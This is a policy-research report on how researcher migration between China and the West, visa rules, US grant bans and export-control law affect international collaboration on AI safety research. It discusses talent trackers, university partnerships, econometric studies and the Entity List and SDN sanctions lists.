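In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update by the same two researchers, which added two papers and brought the total to 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had never had one outside China, down slightly from 55.2% a year before. The number with some American affiliation rose from 49 (24%) to 80 (30%). DeepSeek can clearly recruit within China, but these figures don't show that it has come to rely more on researchers with no affiliations abroad.

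The update also reports that time spent in the United States did not predict whether someone stayed there, but only 13 authors had spent five years or more in the country, which is too few to draw a conclusion.

### The next cohort of students

Today's students will be the mid-career researchers of the 2030s, so enrolment is an early sign of future contact. The Institute of International Education counts foreign students at American universities every year. Its *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students* (2026) reports that 114,043 Chinese graduate students were enrolled in 2025/26, 5% fewer than the year before. Another 61,545 Chinese graduates were working on temporary post-degree permits.

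The number of Chinese undergraduates in the United States has halved since its peak, but the number of Chinese graduate students has fallen by only 16.8% over six years, according to calculations in *中国赴美留学少了一半，全球首次大降温，最新门户开放报告数据惊人* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. The graduate figure matters more here because most of the researchers in the trackers went abroad after a first degree in China. Mathematics and computing attracted 23.3% of all Chinese students in the United States, about 59,000 people, up from 11.2% in 2012/13.

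None of these figures covers only doctoral students from China. Across all nationalities, doctoral enrolment rose by 3% while master's enrolment fell by 22%, so the drop in Chinese graduate students could be mostly among master's students, who less often go on to research. If so, the supply of future Chinese-born AI researchers may be less affected than the headlines suggest.

The most recent signs are worse. The Korea Times' *New international student enrollments in US plunge 15%* (2026) reports that an autumn 2026 survey of 809 American institutions found 15% fewer new international students than a year earlier, and that graduate numbers fell by the same proportion. The institutions blamed visa applications, travel restrictions, costs and competition from other countries. This survey, too, covers all nationalities and subjects.

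Britain had about 150,000 Chinese students in 2023/24, but that total again includes every level and subject, such as one-year master's degrees in finance, which have little to do with AI safety. Hardly anyone moves in the other direction. About 2,700 Americans studied in China in 2024/25, even after a 54% rise in one year. Among NeurIPS authors, Carnegie China found 30 people of Chinese origin working in the United States for every American working in China, down from 46 in 2022. So when a Chinese and a Western researcher know each other well, the Chinese researcher is nearly always the one who moved.

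### Microsoft Research Asia

For about two decades, Chinese researchers could get something like Western research training without leaving Beijing. Microsoft opened a laboratory there in 1998, later named Microsoft Research Asia, and staffed it with both people who had worked in America and young graduates of Chinese universities.

He Kaiming is the most famous alumnus of the American company's Beijing laboratory. He studied at Tsinghua, earned a doctorate in Hong Kong and joined the laboratory, where he and three colleagues wrote the paper on residual networks, a way of training much deeper neural networks than before. According to 凤凰网's summary of the *Washington Post* article, *Nature* found that it was the most cited research paper of the century so far. He is now a tenured professor at MIT and also works for Google DeepMind. His three co-authors later joined Chinese companies.

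Some former staff also speak for China on AI safety. Zhang Ya-Qin, who once ran Microsoft's laboratory, founded an AI institute at Tsinghua and has taken part in IDAIS meetings. Tang Xiao'ou, who led the laboratory's computer vision work, was the first director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. Another group at Microsoft's laboratory, under Xie Xing, has studied how to align language models with human values.

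Microsoft has reduced the laboratory's freedom as relations have worsened. In 2023 it set up a branch in Vancouver and offered to move some of the Beijing researchers there. *The New York Times* reported in January 2024 that Microsoft's leaders had debated what to do with the laboratory. It also reported that researchers in China could not join the small teams with early access to GPT-4, and that the company had limited their work in quantum computing, facial recognition and synthetic media. Microsoft denied that it had discussed closing the laboratory. A few months later, it asked several hundred staff in China who worked on cloud computing and AI to consider moving abroad.

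These restrictions matter particularly for safety research because an employee who can't use the company's newest model before its release can't help test it.

### Chinese-born staff in Western laboratories

Nobody publishes a reliable count of Chinese-born staff at the leading AI companies. The figures that circulate have very different bases:

- A leaked list of the first members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory, which the company set up in 2025, had half of them coming from China.
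- Among the people whom OpenAI credited for GPT-5, 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese university, in *The Economist*'s analysis.

Both figures come from 凤凰网's summary, and they are compatible because Meta's list was a small group of highly paid research hires, while a large model's credits list includes many people in engineering, product and policy. The 15% is a minimum because it leaves out anyone who grew up in China but took all their degrees elsewhere. Neither figure covers safety teams.

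These employees work in a less friendly climate than their predecessors did. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025), reprinted from *The New York Times*, mentions the US government's immigration measures and growing anti-China sentiment in Silicon Valley. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies. That June the *Financial Times* reported that companies including Google and OpenAI had tightened their vetting of staff and recruits for fear of Chinese espionage.

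The companies don't publish their vetting rules, so outsiders can't tell how often they use nationality to decide who gets a job or access to a model's weights. American export law gives them one reason to ask about nationality, because showing certain technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as an export. But American laws against discrimination by national origin make a blanket ban on Chinese-born staff legally risky. A company can more easily restrict which projects its staff work on than whom it hires.

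Yao Shunyu's move from Anthropic to Google DeepMind in September 2025 is the clearest case of someone leaving a company over its position on China. Yao, a physicist from Tsinghua and Stanford, had worked on Anthropic's models. That month, Anthropic stopped serving businesses majority-owned from China or other countries it does not support, wherever the businesses are based. It said that such companies could be forced to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and could use its models to help a rival military or to develop competing AI. The rule applied to customers, not staff. In a personal blog post, Yao objected to Anthropic's description of China as an "adversarial nation" and said this was about 40% of the reason for leaving. Yao added that most people at Anthropic would probably disagree with the description.

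Yao, a Chinese-born researcher, moved from one Western laboratory to another because of the dispute and did not go back to China. A tracker that records only countries would have missed the move. The case also shows that what a company says publicly can lead staff to leave even when its personnel rules stay the same.

### Careers in AI safety

No career tracker covers AI safety, so this section looks at individual careers instead. The five people below are prominent, and prominent people keep foreign contacts more easily than most.

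**Dawn Song** earned a bachelor's degree in physics at Tsinghua, moved to the United States for graduate work and has been a professor at Berkeley since 2007, working on computer security and the safety of AI systems. In 2024 Song joined Yoshua Bengio, three Tsinghua professors (Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin) and 20 others in writing a policy paper on managing extreme AI risks, published in *Science*. The paper is a public tie between Song and Tsinghua, though co-writing a policy paper is not the same as running experiments together.

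**Lilian Weng** went from Peking University to a doctorate at Indiana University and then to OpenAI, where she eventually led the safety systems team. She published few papers there with outside researchers. In November 2024, shortly before announcing her departure, she gave a talk on AI safety to a large Chinese audience at an event held by the video site Bilibili. Publication records alone would show almost no connection between her and China.

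**Yang Yaodong** studied in Hefei, took a master's and a doctorate in London and taught at King's College London. He then moved to Peking University, where he leads a group on alignment, the effort to make models do what people intend. He has kept publishing with his former supervisor, Jun Wang of University College London. One of their papers, which appeared at NeurIPS in 2022 after his move, was about teaching several AI agents to act together and was only loosely related to safety.

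**Zhou Bowen** earned a doctorate in Colorado and spent well over a decade at IBM Research in New York before returning to China in 2017 to work for the online retailer JD.com. He later joined Tsinghua and became director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, where he has argued that safety should advance at the same pace as capability. While at IBM he wrote a paper on language processing with Bengio, which shows that they knew each other then but not that they have stayed in touch.

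**Andrew Yao**, the leading figure in Chinese technical safety research, moved from Princeton to Tsinghua in 2004 and set up an elite computer science class whose graduates now work in both countries. Two decades later he signed statements on AI risk with Western scientists of his generation. Yao was born in Shanghai but grew up in Taiwan and took his first degree there, so a tracker that uses first degrees to identify Chinese-born researchers would leave him out.

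Three of these researchers (Song, Yang and Yao) have visible professional ties across the border after their moves. Song's and Yao's ties come from statements and policy papers, and Yang's come from ordinary technical work that predates his interest in safety. None of the three cases shows that a shared laboratory led to a joint safety experiment.

### Does movement build ties or replace them?

A move can do either, depending on whether the person who moves keeps working with the people left behind.

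Simple arithmetic helps here. Take all possible pairs of researchers with Chinese first degrees, and let p be the share of these researchers who work in China. A pair can form a cross-border tie only if one member is inside China and the other outside, and the share of such pairs is 2p(1 − p). In 2022, when p was 0.57, the share was 49%. In 2025, with p at 0.69, it was 43%. The maximum, 50%, occurs when half the group is on each side. Old classmates would have few cross-border ties if everyone emigrated, and equally few if everyone stayed at home. The fall from 49% to 43% is real but modest, and with so many more authors the number of such pairs has grown. ("Outside China" includes places such as Singapore, so not all of these ties would be with the West.)

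The arithmetic counts only opportunities, and people don't take all of them. Yang Zhilin earned a bachelor's degree at Tsinghua and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, where Yang wrote widely cited papers with some of the best-known researchers in AI. In 2023 Yang founded Moonshot AI in China, and American start-ups now build on its Kimi models. Sheehan and Zhuang give this as an example of how intertwined the two research communities remain. But using Kimi, like using Llama or Qwen, requires no contact with its developers, and a company founder has commercial reasons not to discuss unpublished work with former colleagues. For safety research, a researcher who returns as a professor is probably a more useful contact, since professors gain from joint papers and can usually publish what they find.

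The people who never go abroad are a bigger concern for future ties than those who return. Returnees can write to their former supervisors in the West, but more than half of DeepSeek's authors have no former supervisor there. Neither do many of the 69% of Chinese-trained NeurIPS authors who now work in China. In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, a researcher at RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, expects elite researchers and founders to keep moving while students and mid-career engineers find it harder to do so. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li says, meaning the know-how that people pick up by working next to each other.

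Safety research relies a good deal on tacit knowledge. Researchers learn partly from experience how to tell whether a model is hiding an ability, or which test results to distrust, and failed attempts rarely get published. But the Chinese safety field is young and works largely from public papers, so it may have depended less on returnees than chip design or biology did.

None of the tracking studies measures whether researchers stay in contact with their colleagues after moving to another country. Measuring this would require linking career histories to publication records and comparing pairs of colleagues before and after one of them moved, with pairs in which neither moved as a control. OpenReview and OpenAlex already contain most of the data, but a study limited to safety researchers would cover only a few hundred careers and would first have to distinguish between researchers with the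 same name.

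## Studies of policy effects: visas and research-security rules

Western governments have made almost no rules specifically for AI safety research with China. Safety researchers are subject to the general rules on visas, grants and security, and the best studies of how those rules affect research cover biomedicine or science as a whole.

### Prosecutions, visas and disclosure in the United States

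The US Department of Justice ran the China Initiative from November 2018 to February 2022 (*Evolving landscape of US-China science collaboration*, 2023). It was meant to stop trade-secret theft and other economic espionage. The department argued that around 60% of trade-secret theft cases had at least some connection with China, a figure that *Changes in co-publication patterns among China, the European Union (28)* (2022) quotes. But several of the cases against professors were about undeclared Chinese jobs and grants, not stolen technology, and the prosecutors' record was mixed. In September 2021 a judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee. That December a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of lying about a paid role in a Chinese recruitment programme and hiding the income. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT.

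In a separate campaign that began in 2018, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, wrote to universities about scientists it suspected of hiding foreign ties. By early 2023 it had asked about 246 people, of whom 103 had lost their jobs, *Science* reported. Most of them never faced criminal charges.

President Trump signed Proclamation 10043 in May 2020. It bars Chinese nationals from entering the United States on student or exchange visas for graduate study or research if they have links to an organisation that supports "military-civil fusion", China's policy of making civilian research serve its armed forces. Having once studied at one is enough. The government has never published a list of these organisations, so applicants can't check whether their old university counts. CSET estimated in 2021 that the rule could block 3,000 to 5,000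 of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who start American graduate programmes in science and engineering each year. The Biden administration kept the proclamation, which has no end date.

Disclosure rules came next, through a presidential memorandum in January 2021 and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Applicants for federal grants must declare their foreign posts and funding, and they may not belong to a "malign" foreign talent programme. The rules don't forbid writing papers with Chinese colleagues, but an applicant who forgets to declare an affiliation can face legal problems.

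In May 2025 Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, announced the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in "critical fields". Within weeks Trump said Chinese students were welcome, and in August he spoke of admitting 600,000. The main measures since then have affected all foreign students. In July 2026 the government moved to limit student visas to four years, according to CNA's *US limits stays of students, journalists* (2026). Quaggin (2026) reported in *US to toughen up visa regulations for Chinese journalists, foreign students* that officials said the changes would combat fraud and protect national security, while legal experts condemned them. American doctorates usually take longer than four years, so many doctoral students would have to ask for more time midway through their research.

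The government also proposed a $70,000 fee for foreign students who want to work in the United States after graduating, according to PBS News' *How the Trump administration’s crackdown on international students could affect the economy* (2026). An AI company could easily pay the fee for a researcher it wanted to hire, but a small safety nonprofit or a university laboratory might be unable to.

### Grant bans

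Visa rules affect which researchers can move between countries. Grant rules, which changed a great deal in 2026, can stop two researchers from writing papers together even if both stay in their home countries.

Congress had considered a very broad ban the year before. The House of Representatives put the SAFE Research Act into its version of the annual defence bill. The act would have stopped every federal research agency from funding researchers who collaborated with "foreign adversaries" or had done so in the previous five years. Collaboration included research agreements, study-abroad programmes and conference participation, according to the University of Washington's *FY26 NDAA Conference Bill Is Released* (2025). The American Institute of Physics reported that two university associations objected to the act's "enormously broad definitions". More than 750 scholars signed a letter against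 it, according to the Asian American Scholar Forum's *Victory for American Research* (2025). Negotiators left the act out of the final bill in December 2025, so it did not become law.

The final bill did extend a narrower limit. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, keeps the Section 1286 list of foreign institutions that it considers a risk to American research. According to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*, since October 2025 the department has not been allowed to fund fundamental research done in collaboration with a listed institution or any of its employees, or with its equipment. In April 2026 the department widened the ban to institutions on any US government restricted list, according to the Select Committee on China's *Chairman Moolenaar Supports Department of War's Adoption of Sweeping Research Security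 Prohibition* (2026).

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic computer science, followed in July. Until then it had approved collaborations case by case, weighing risks against benefits. It now plans to ban the use of its money for work with restricted institutions and their employees (Quaggin, 2026, *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*). By the summer of 2026, two agencies had adopted or planned a version of the ban that Congress had rejected, though they limited it to listed institutions and did not count past collaborations.

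NSF was still working out the details of its ban in late 2026. It intended to introduce the ban in the fiscal year that began on 1 October, and according to the University of South Alabama's *Research Security* page, it has already begun adding the restrictions. The law firm Steptoe noted in *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* that NSF had not defined "research collaboration" or said whether the ban would cover existing grants. Universities and senior researchers will have to certify that they comply, and a recklessly false certification could lead to penalties under the False Claims Act, the main American law against defrauding the government.

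The U.S. Congress' *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act*, a bill that would apply the same rule to every federal agency, has been in committee since May 2026. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a new defence bill that the House received in December, would extend the Pentagon's limit again.

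### Which safety researchers the bans reach

The Pentagon's July 2026 list has 130 institutions, 88 of them in mainland China, according to Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’*. It includes Fudan University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the University of Science and Technology of China and Beihang University, all of which do a lot of AI research. It does not include Peking, Zhejiang or Beijing Normal universities, Shanghai AI Laboratory or Concordia AI. Tsinghua, the centre of Chinese safety research, appears only through its Center for International Security and Strategy, which has held talks on military AI with the Brookings Institution. The list also covers the Chinese Academy of Sciences "and select affiliates". It names ten affiliates but not the Institute of Automation, which leads the Beijing safety laboratory, so it is unclear whether the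 institute is covered.

NSF will also use lists other than the Pentagon's, such as the Commerce Department's Entity List, which includes the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Estimates of the ban's reach differ a lot. *Science*, as quoted in SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*, reported that it covered nearly all Chinese research institutions, while AIP's *The Week of July 13, 2026* (2026) refers to "some Chinese universities". The ban's reach in AI safety depends mostly on how the lists treat Tsinghua and Peking universities.

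Suppose a Berkeley professor has an NSF grant for testing language models and wants to write with two friends, one at Peking University and one at Fudan. She can bring her Peking friend into the project unless Peking is on one of the other lists, but she can't include her Fudan friend, even unpaid. As Steptoe describes the policy, she could still write with him on a separate project funded by a private donor. But the Department of War warns that working with anyone affiliated with a listed institution may hurt a researcher's eligibility for federal money, and a cautious university lawyer would probably advise against it.

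The grant bans should matter much less to researchers at Anthropic or METR than to university groups, because companies and nonprofits pay for most of their research without federal grants. NSF has supported AI safety directly, for instance through a $20 million programme on safe learning systems that it announced with the charitable funder Open Philanthropy in 2022. The bans therefore affect Western academics most, who are also the most used to publishing with colleagues abroad.

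### Britain, Canada and the European Union

Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme requires many foreign postgraduates to get clearance before they arrive to study sensitive subjects, including computer science and AI. Since 2021 the scheme has also covered researchers. Citizens of the EU, the United States and several other allies are exempt. Officials rejected 128 applicants in 2020 and 1,104 in 2022, according to figures in *The Guardian*. Part of that increase must come from the 2021 expansion, and the figures cover all subjects and nationalities.

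Under a Canadian policy in force since May 2024, federal funders reject a proposal if it both aims to advance a technology on a sensitive list, which includes AI, and has a team member with a current link to one of about 100 named research organisations, most of them Chinese. A safety researcher might be able to argue that the policy doesn't apply, because it is debatable whether a new way to test a model "advances" AI.

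Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, has kept Chinese organisations out of its "innovation actions", the projects that turn research into products. Gallo and colleagues describe this as a restriction on close-to-market work and add that attempts to fund research jointly with China have had limited success.

| Rule | What triggers it | Does nationality matter? | Effect on a joint AI safety project |
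| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US grant bans | A partner at a listed institution | No | The American side can't use the grant |
| US Proclamation 10043 | A past or present link to military-civil fusion | Yes, Chinese nationals only | The partner can't come for graduate study or research |
| British vetting | A sensitive subject | Yes, with exemptions for allies | The partner may wait for clearance or be refused; remote work can go ahead |
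| Canadian grant policy | A sensitive technology and a current link to a named organisation | No | The project loses federal money if both conditions hold |
| EU innovation actions | A Chinese organisation in a project close to the market | No | Little under this rule, since most safety research is far from a product |

The American bans are unusual because they apply to any joint research with a listed institution, whatever the topic. They treat a paper on making models refuse to help with bioweapons the same as one on missile guidance.

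### The case for the rules and the universities' replies

The Pentagon says it listed the 130 institutions because they do things that make misuse of American-funded research more likely. It says in its announcement that it has "confirmed" this, but the list gives no evidence for individual institutions, so outsiders can't tell why Fudan University is on it and Peking University isn't.

*CCP on the Quad* (2024), a report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party and the House education committee, counted about 8,800 papers with Pentagon funding and Chinese co-authors over roughly a decade. In more than 2,000 of them, a co-author worked for an institution in China's defence research system. A second report by the select committee, *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), found over 1,400 Pentagon-funded papers with Chinese co-authors in two years, more than half of them with partners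 linked to Chinese defence research. Both reports cover all fields, not just AI safety.

These counts prove that public money supported joint work with military-linked institutions, but not that secrets leaked, since anyone in China can read a published paper. The committee's case depends on what collaborators share outside their papers, such as know-how, unpublished results and access to laboratories. That is a serious argument, because collaborators do share such things, but a count of publications can't measure this sharing.

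Universities have closed several partnerships under this pressure. In September 2024 Georgia Tech announced it would leave its joint institute with Tianjin University in Shenzhen, and Berkeley said it was giving up its share of a joint institute with Tsinghua in the same city. The University of Michigan ended its long partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong in January 2025. Georgia Tech told the committee that its institute had only taught students and had done no research. Berkeley said its faculty did only research that they published openly. Neither reply deals with defence-linked co-authors elsewhere in the two universities.

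Hollingsworth (2026), in *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions*, reported that in August 2026 the Pentagon gave 30 universities two weeks to review their existing foreign partnerships and end any problematic ones, or risk losing funding. Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, objected that the order implied wrongdoing without evidence. She said that the council had helped draw up the first version of the list, that most of its members had since moved away from the institutions on it, and that universities might now be blamed for partnerships that predated the list.

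All 30 audited universities complied, taking more than 80 actions to end relationships, according to *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026). That is fewer than three per university, which fits Spreitzer's account that most had already pulled back. Some of the actions were precautionary and ended ties with institutions that were not on the list. Universities evidently went further than the written rule required, so a count of listed institutions will understate the rule's effect. The Pentagon didn't say how many of the relationships involved AI. John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee on the CCP, called the collaborations "dangerous" in the committee's press release *Moolenaar* (2026) and asked other agencies to follow the Pentagon's example.

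China's commerce ministry objected to the list in July and promised measures to protect Chinese institutions, according to Xinhua's *China opposes U.S. move to sanction Chinese research institutions* (2026).

In ChinaFile's *Can the U.S. Find a Balance between Scientific Openness and Security?* (2025), the human-rights researcher Yaqiu Wang accepts that Chinese espionage is a real threat but argues that it doesn't justify persecuting innocent scientists. She points out that many Chinese scientists come to the United States to escape censorship, corrupt grant-making and compulsory political classes. Driving them away would help the Chinese government, which the rules are meant to counter. Linwei Ding, whom a jury convicted in January 2026 of stealing from Google, was a company employee, so grant rules would not have prevented his thefts.

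### How to estimate an effect

*Changes in co-publication patterns among China, the European Union (28)* documents a sharp fall in joint Chinese-US papers in 2021. But the pandemic had closed laboratories and borders by then, so the fall alone doesn't show the effect of the China Initiative.

Economists deal with this problem by comparing two groups, one that a policy affects and one that it doesn't, before and after the policy starts. They subtract the second group's change from the first group's change, which is why they call the method difference-in-differences. Here is an example with invented numbers of papers per scientist per year:

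| | Before 2018 | After 2018 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scientists with Chinese partners | 4.0 | 4.2 | +0.2 |
| Scientists with other foreign partners | 4.0 | 4.6 | +0.6 |

After 2018, scientists with Chinese partners published 0.2 more papers a year than before, while the comparison group published 0.6 more. Without the policy, the first group would presumably also have gained 0.6, reaching 4.6 papers a year. The estimated effect is therefore 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 papers a year, or about 9% fewer than the expected 4.6. A simple before-and-after comparison would miss this effect because the first group's output still rose.

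The estimated effect is uncertain because the method assumes that the two groups would have changed in parallel without the policy. Researchers check whether the groups did so in earlier years, but they can't rule out that something else affected one group more around the time the policy began.

### Effects on scientists in the United States and China

Ruixue Jia and colleagues studied the NIH investigations in a 2024 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They followed more than 113,000 American scientists from 2010 to 2021 and compared those who had worked with Chinese colleagues with those who had other foreign collaborators. The first group became less productive after the investigations began, especially when papers were weighted by citations. The decline was larger in fields that had received more NIH money and had more collaboration with China.

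That last result is the best evidence that the investigations were the cause, since a general cooling towards China should have affected well-funded and poorly funded fields about equally. But the pandemic may also have contributed. China kept its borders shut for longer than most countries, so scientists with Chinese partners may have lost more in 2020 and 2021 than those with partners in Germany, regardless of what NIH did.

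*Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), by Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and co-authors, avoids part of this problem because its estimates for students stop in 2019. Using CVs and publication records, the researchers found that ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to attend an American doctoral programme between 2016 and 2019. Those who did attend became 4% less likely to stay after graduating. Both groups more often chose another English-speaking country instead, so some of those the United States lost probably went to Britain, Canada or Australia and still became Western-affiliated.

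As tension between the United States and China rose, researchers in China cited American science much less, while American researchers cited Chinese work as often as before. Ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States became 2% to 6% less productive. The study measures the effect of rising tension in general, not of any one rule, and its category of ethnically Chinese scientists will include people who grew up in America or Taiwan.

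*Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Co-authors?*, a 2023 discussion paper by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, suggests that the China Initiative also affected researchers in China, whom American prosecutors could not have charged. Those who had written with Americans before the initiative published lower-quality work afterwards, on average, than comparable colleagues. They also wrote less with Americans and moved towards more basic research. The losses were largest among the most productive researchers.

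### Fear and departure

For *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 Chinese-origin professors with tenured or tenure-track jobs at American universities. In the version they published in 2023, 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, 61% had thought about leaving the United States, and 45% of those who had held federal grants now wanted to avoid applying for them.

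The survey has no comparison group and no earlier round, so it can't show how much of this fear began with the China Initiative. People who felt threatened may also have been more likely to respond. The result about grants is still important. If professors avoid federal money because of the rules attached to it, those rules affect people who have done nothing wrong and have never been investigated.

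Xie and colleagues also traced affiliations in more than 2.3 million papers and found a steady rise in Chinese-origin scientists returning to China. In the published version, the number of Chinese-descent scientists leaving the United States for any country rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021. Departures had been rising for years before the China Initiative began in 2018, and the number of Chinese-descent scientists in the United States had also grown, so the initiative can explain only part of the increase.

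*Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024), the study most closely related to AI, covers 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent at American universities. It reports that about half have seven years of faculty experience or less, and presents the shortage of older professors as confirmation that tensions drove people out.

The study's figures are not evidence that these professors have been leaving. The study also finds that their cumulative number grew by about 10% a year from 2000. A group that grows at that rate almost doubles in seven years (1.1⁷ = 1.95), so 49% of its members will have arrived in the past seven years even if nobody leaves. Detecting departures would require an old staff list to compare with today's, or the same figures for computer scientists of other backgrounds. The data do show that American universities hired some 500 of these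 professors after the China Initiative began.

### Do the results apply to AI safety?

The feelings that Xie and colleagues recorded have not led to a mass departure in AI. Most of the Chinese-trained AI researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed were still at American institutions in 2025. Leaving is harder than considering it, and AI researchers can move more easily than most biologists to a company that pays well and needs no federal grant. The biomedical results therefore probably overstate how many safety researchers such rules would push out of the country. They may understate how many would stop publishing with Chinese colleagues, because researchers who move to a company tend to stop too.

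Jia found that productivity suffered more in fields with more NIH money. Safety research gets much of its money from companies and donors, so a federal crackdown should harm it less overall than it harmed biomedicine. Safety research is also easier to do remotely than biology, which may depend on a partner's samples or patients.

The studies, however, measured the effects of milder rules than those of 2026. The NIH investigations were mainly about failing to declare Chinese ties, and a professor who declared everything could keep those ties. Under the new bans, declaring a project with Fudan doesn't make it eligible for Pentagon or NSF money. The older estimates are therefore more useful for judging indirect effects, such as caution and avoided grants, than for predicting the direct impact of an outright ban.

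Flynn and Glennon's citation result applies least well to AI safety. The launch of the Tsinghua safety hub suggests that Chinese safety researchers follow Western work closely, and nobody has tested whether they cite it less than they used to. Any estimate for AI research as a whole would also have to account for the drift that Gallo and colleagues found, which began long before the China Initiative.

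The 2026 list allows a useful comparison because it covers Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong but not Peking or Zhejiang. Researchers could check whether Americans' joint AI papers with the two listed universities fall relative to those with the two unlisted ones. They will have to wait, because many papers that appear in 2026 and 2027 come from projects that began before the bans. Universities may also cut work with the unlisted pair as a precaution, which would make the bans' effect harder to measure.

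Safety research alone may be too small for such a test. If American and Chinese researchers wrote 200 joint safety papers a year, the totals for two years would typically differ by about 20 papers by chance alone (the square root of 200 + 200), so a fall of less than about 40 papers, or 20%, would be hard to distinguish from chance. An effect of 2% to 6%, like the one on Chinese-American scientists' productivity, would be too small to detect.

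## Legal texts: the Entity List, sanctions and export controls

Export law governs what a researcher may send, show or explain to a foreign colleague. Unlike grant rules, which determine which joint projects can receive public money, it applies whoever funds the work, to Anthropic and METR as much as to a university. The American rules described here have no exemption for AI safety research.

### What an Entity List entry forbids

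The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has published the Entity List since 1997. The list names foreign companies, universities, research institutes and individuals. A committee of several departments can add a name by majority vote but has to be unanimous to remove one, according to a Federal Register notice (2025).

Sending a listed organisation anything "subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations) may require a licence. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* includes in this category almost everything inside the United States, American products wherever they are, and some foreign products that rely on American technology. The category covers software and know-how as well as goods, so an Oxford researcher who forwards unpublished American software to a listed institute could need a licence.

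Some entries cover only certain items, while others cover everything subject to the EAR, even an ordinary laptop. BIS most often reviews applications under a "presumption of denial" (BIS, *Entity List FAQs*, 2016, last updated November 2025), so applicants should expect a refusal.

An American organisation may still lawfully meet a listed institute, buy from it, hire its former staff and do research with it, provided it transfers nothing subject to the EAR without a licence. BIS has no power over imports, so its rules don't stop the institute from sending its own data and code to Berkeley. But BIS treats every transaction with a listed organisation as a "red flag", so the American side should look into it more carefully. Violations can bring civil or criminal penalties.

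An entry covers an organisation's branches but not its parent or its separately incorporated subsidiaries. In September 2025 BIS tried to close this gap with a rule that extended entries to foreign companies in which listed organisations own 50% or more, alone or together. Such companies could ask BIS to modify their treatment (BIS, 2025). That November BIS suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. As of December 2026, entries therefore still do not cover subsidiaries, but they will when the suspension ends unless BIS acts again.

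In AI safety, the 50% rule would matter mostly for companies, because universities and non-profit institutes don't usually have shareholders. The rule extends restrictions only from owners to the companies they own. It would cover a start-up owned mainly by a company on the list, but it wouldn't cover a university just because one of its spin-offs was on the list.

### The SDN list and the Pentagon's list of military companies

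The Treasury's SDN list is much stricter. Americans must freeze the property of anyone on it and generally may not provide services to them or accept services from them. The Treasury already applies its own 50% rule. Sanctions law usually exempts existing information, such as a finished article, but helping to write a new one can count as a service. An organisation can be on the Entity List without being on the SDN list, which mattered in the 2026 dispute over who could submit papers to NeurIPS.

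The Pentagon also keeps a list of Chinese military companies, which Congress created in Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law. It names companies that operate in the United States and that the Pentagon considers linked to China's armed forces, and it is separate from the Pentagon's Section 1286 list of risky research institutions. Tencent was added in January 2025. Being listed doesn't ban trade or joint research, but since June 2026 the Pentagon may not sign contracts with listed companies. The Pentagon also now refuses to fund research with institutions on any government restricted list, so an American professor who writes a paper with a listed company's laboratory could probably lose a Pentagon grant.

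| List | Kept by | Main effect | A joint paper without federal money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entity List | Commerce | Licences for goods, software and know-how | Lawful if the partners share only what the EAR exclude |
| SDN list | Treasury | Ban on almost all dealings | Legally risky without a Treasury licence |
| Section 1260H list | Pentagon | Ban on Pentagon contracts | Lawful |
| Section 1286 list | Pentagon | Ban on Pentagon research funding | Lawful |

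### Published information and fundamental research

Two exclusions keep most academic work outside the EAR. The first covers published information, meaning software or know-how that anyone can obtain and pass on freely, for instance from a public website or at an open conference. It also lets a researcher send an unpublished manuscript, dataset or algorithm to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers or the organisers of an open conference, provided the researcher intends to make it public if it is accepted. The exclusion does not cover some encryption software.

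The second exclusion is for fundamental research. BIS defines this as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no proprietary or national-security restrictions. The exclusion covers a project's results but not its inputs. If a company lends a university its confidential test suite, the suite remains subject to the EAR even when the university plans to publish every result. The company may check a draft for its own secrets, but if it can block the findings, the exclusion no longer applies.

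Most academic AI papers meet these conditions easily, but safety researchers sometimes hold back their most dangerous findings, and software or know-how that they decide to restrict can become subject to the EAR. A team that publishes a working attack on a language model can share it with a listed institute. If the team withholds the attack to keep it from criminals, it may need a licence to show it to its own Chinese co-authors.

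### Deemed exports

Under the deemed-export rule, sharing controlled know-how or source code with a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, even if they only hear it in conversation or see it on a screen. For software, the rule covers only source code, the form that programmers can read, and not compiled programs.

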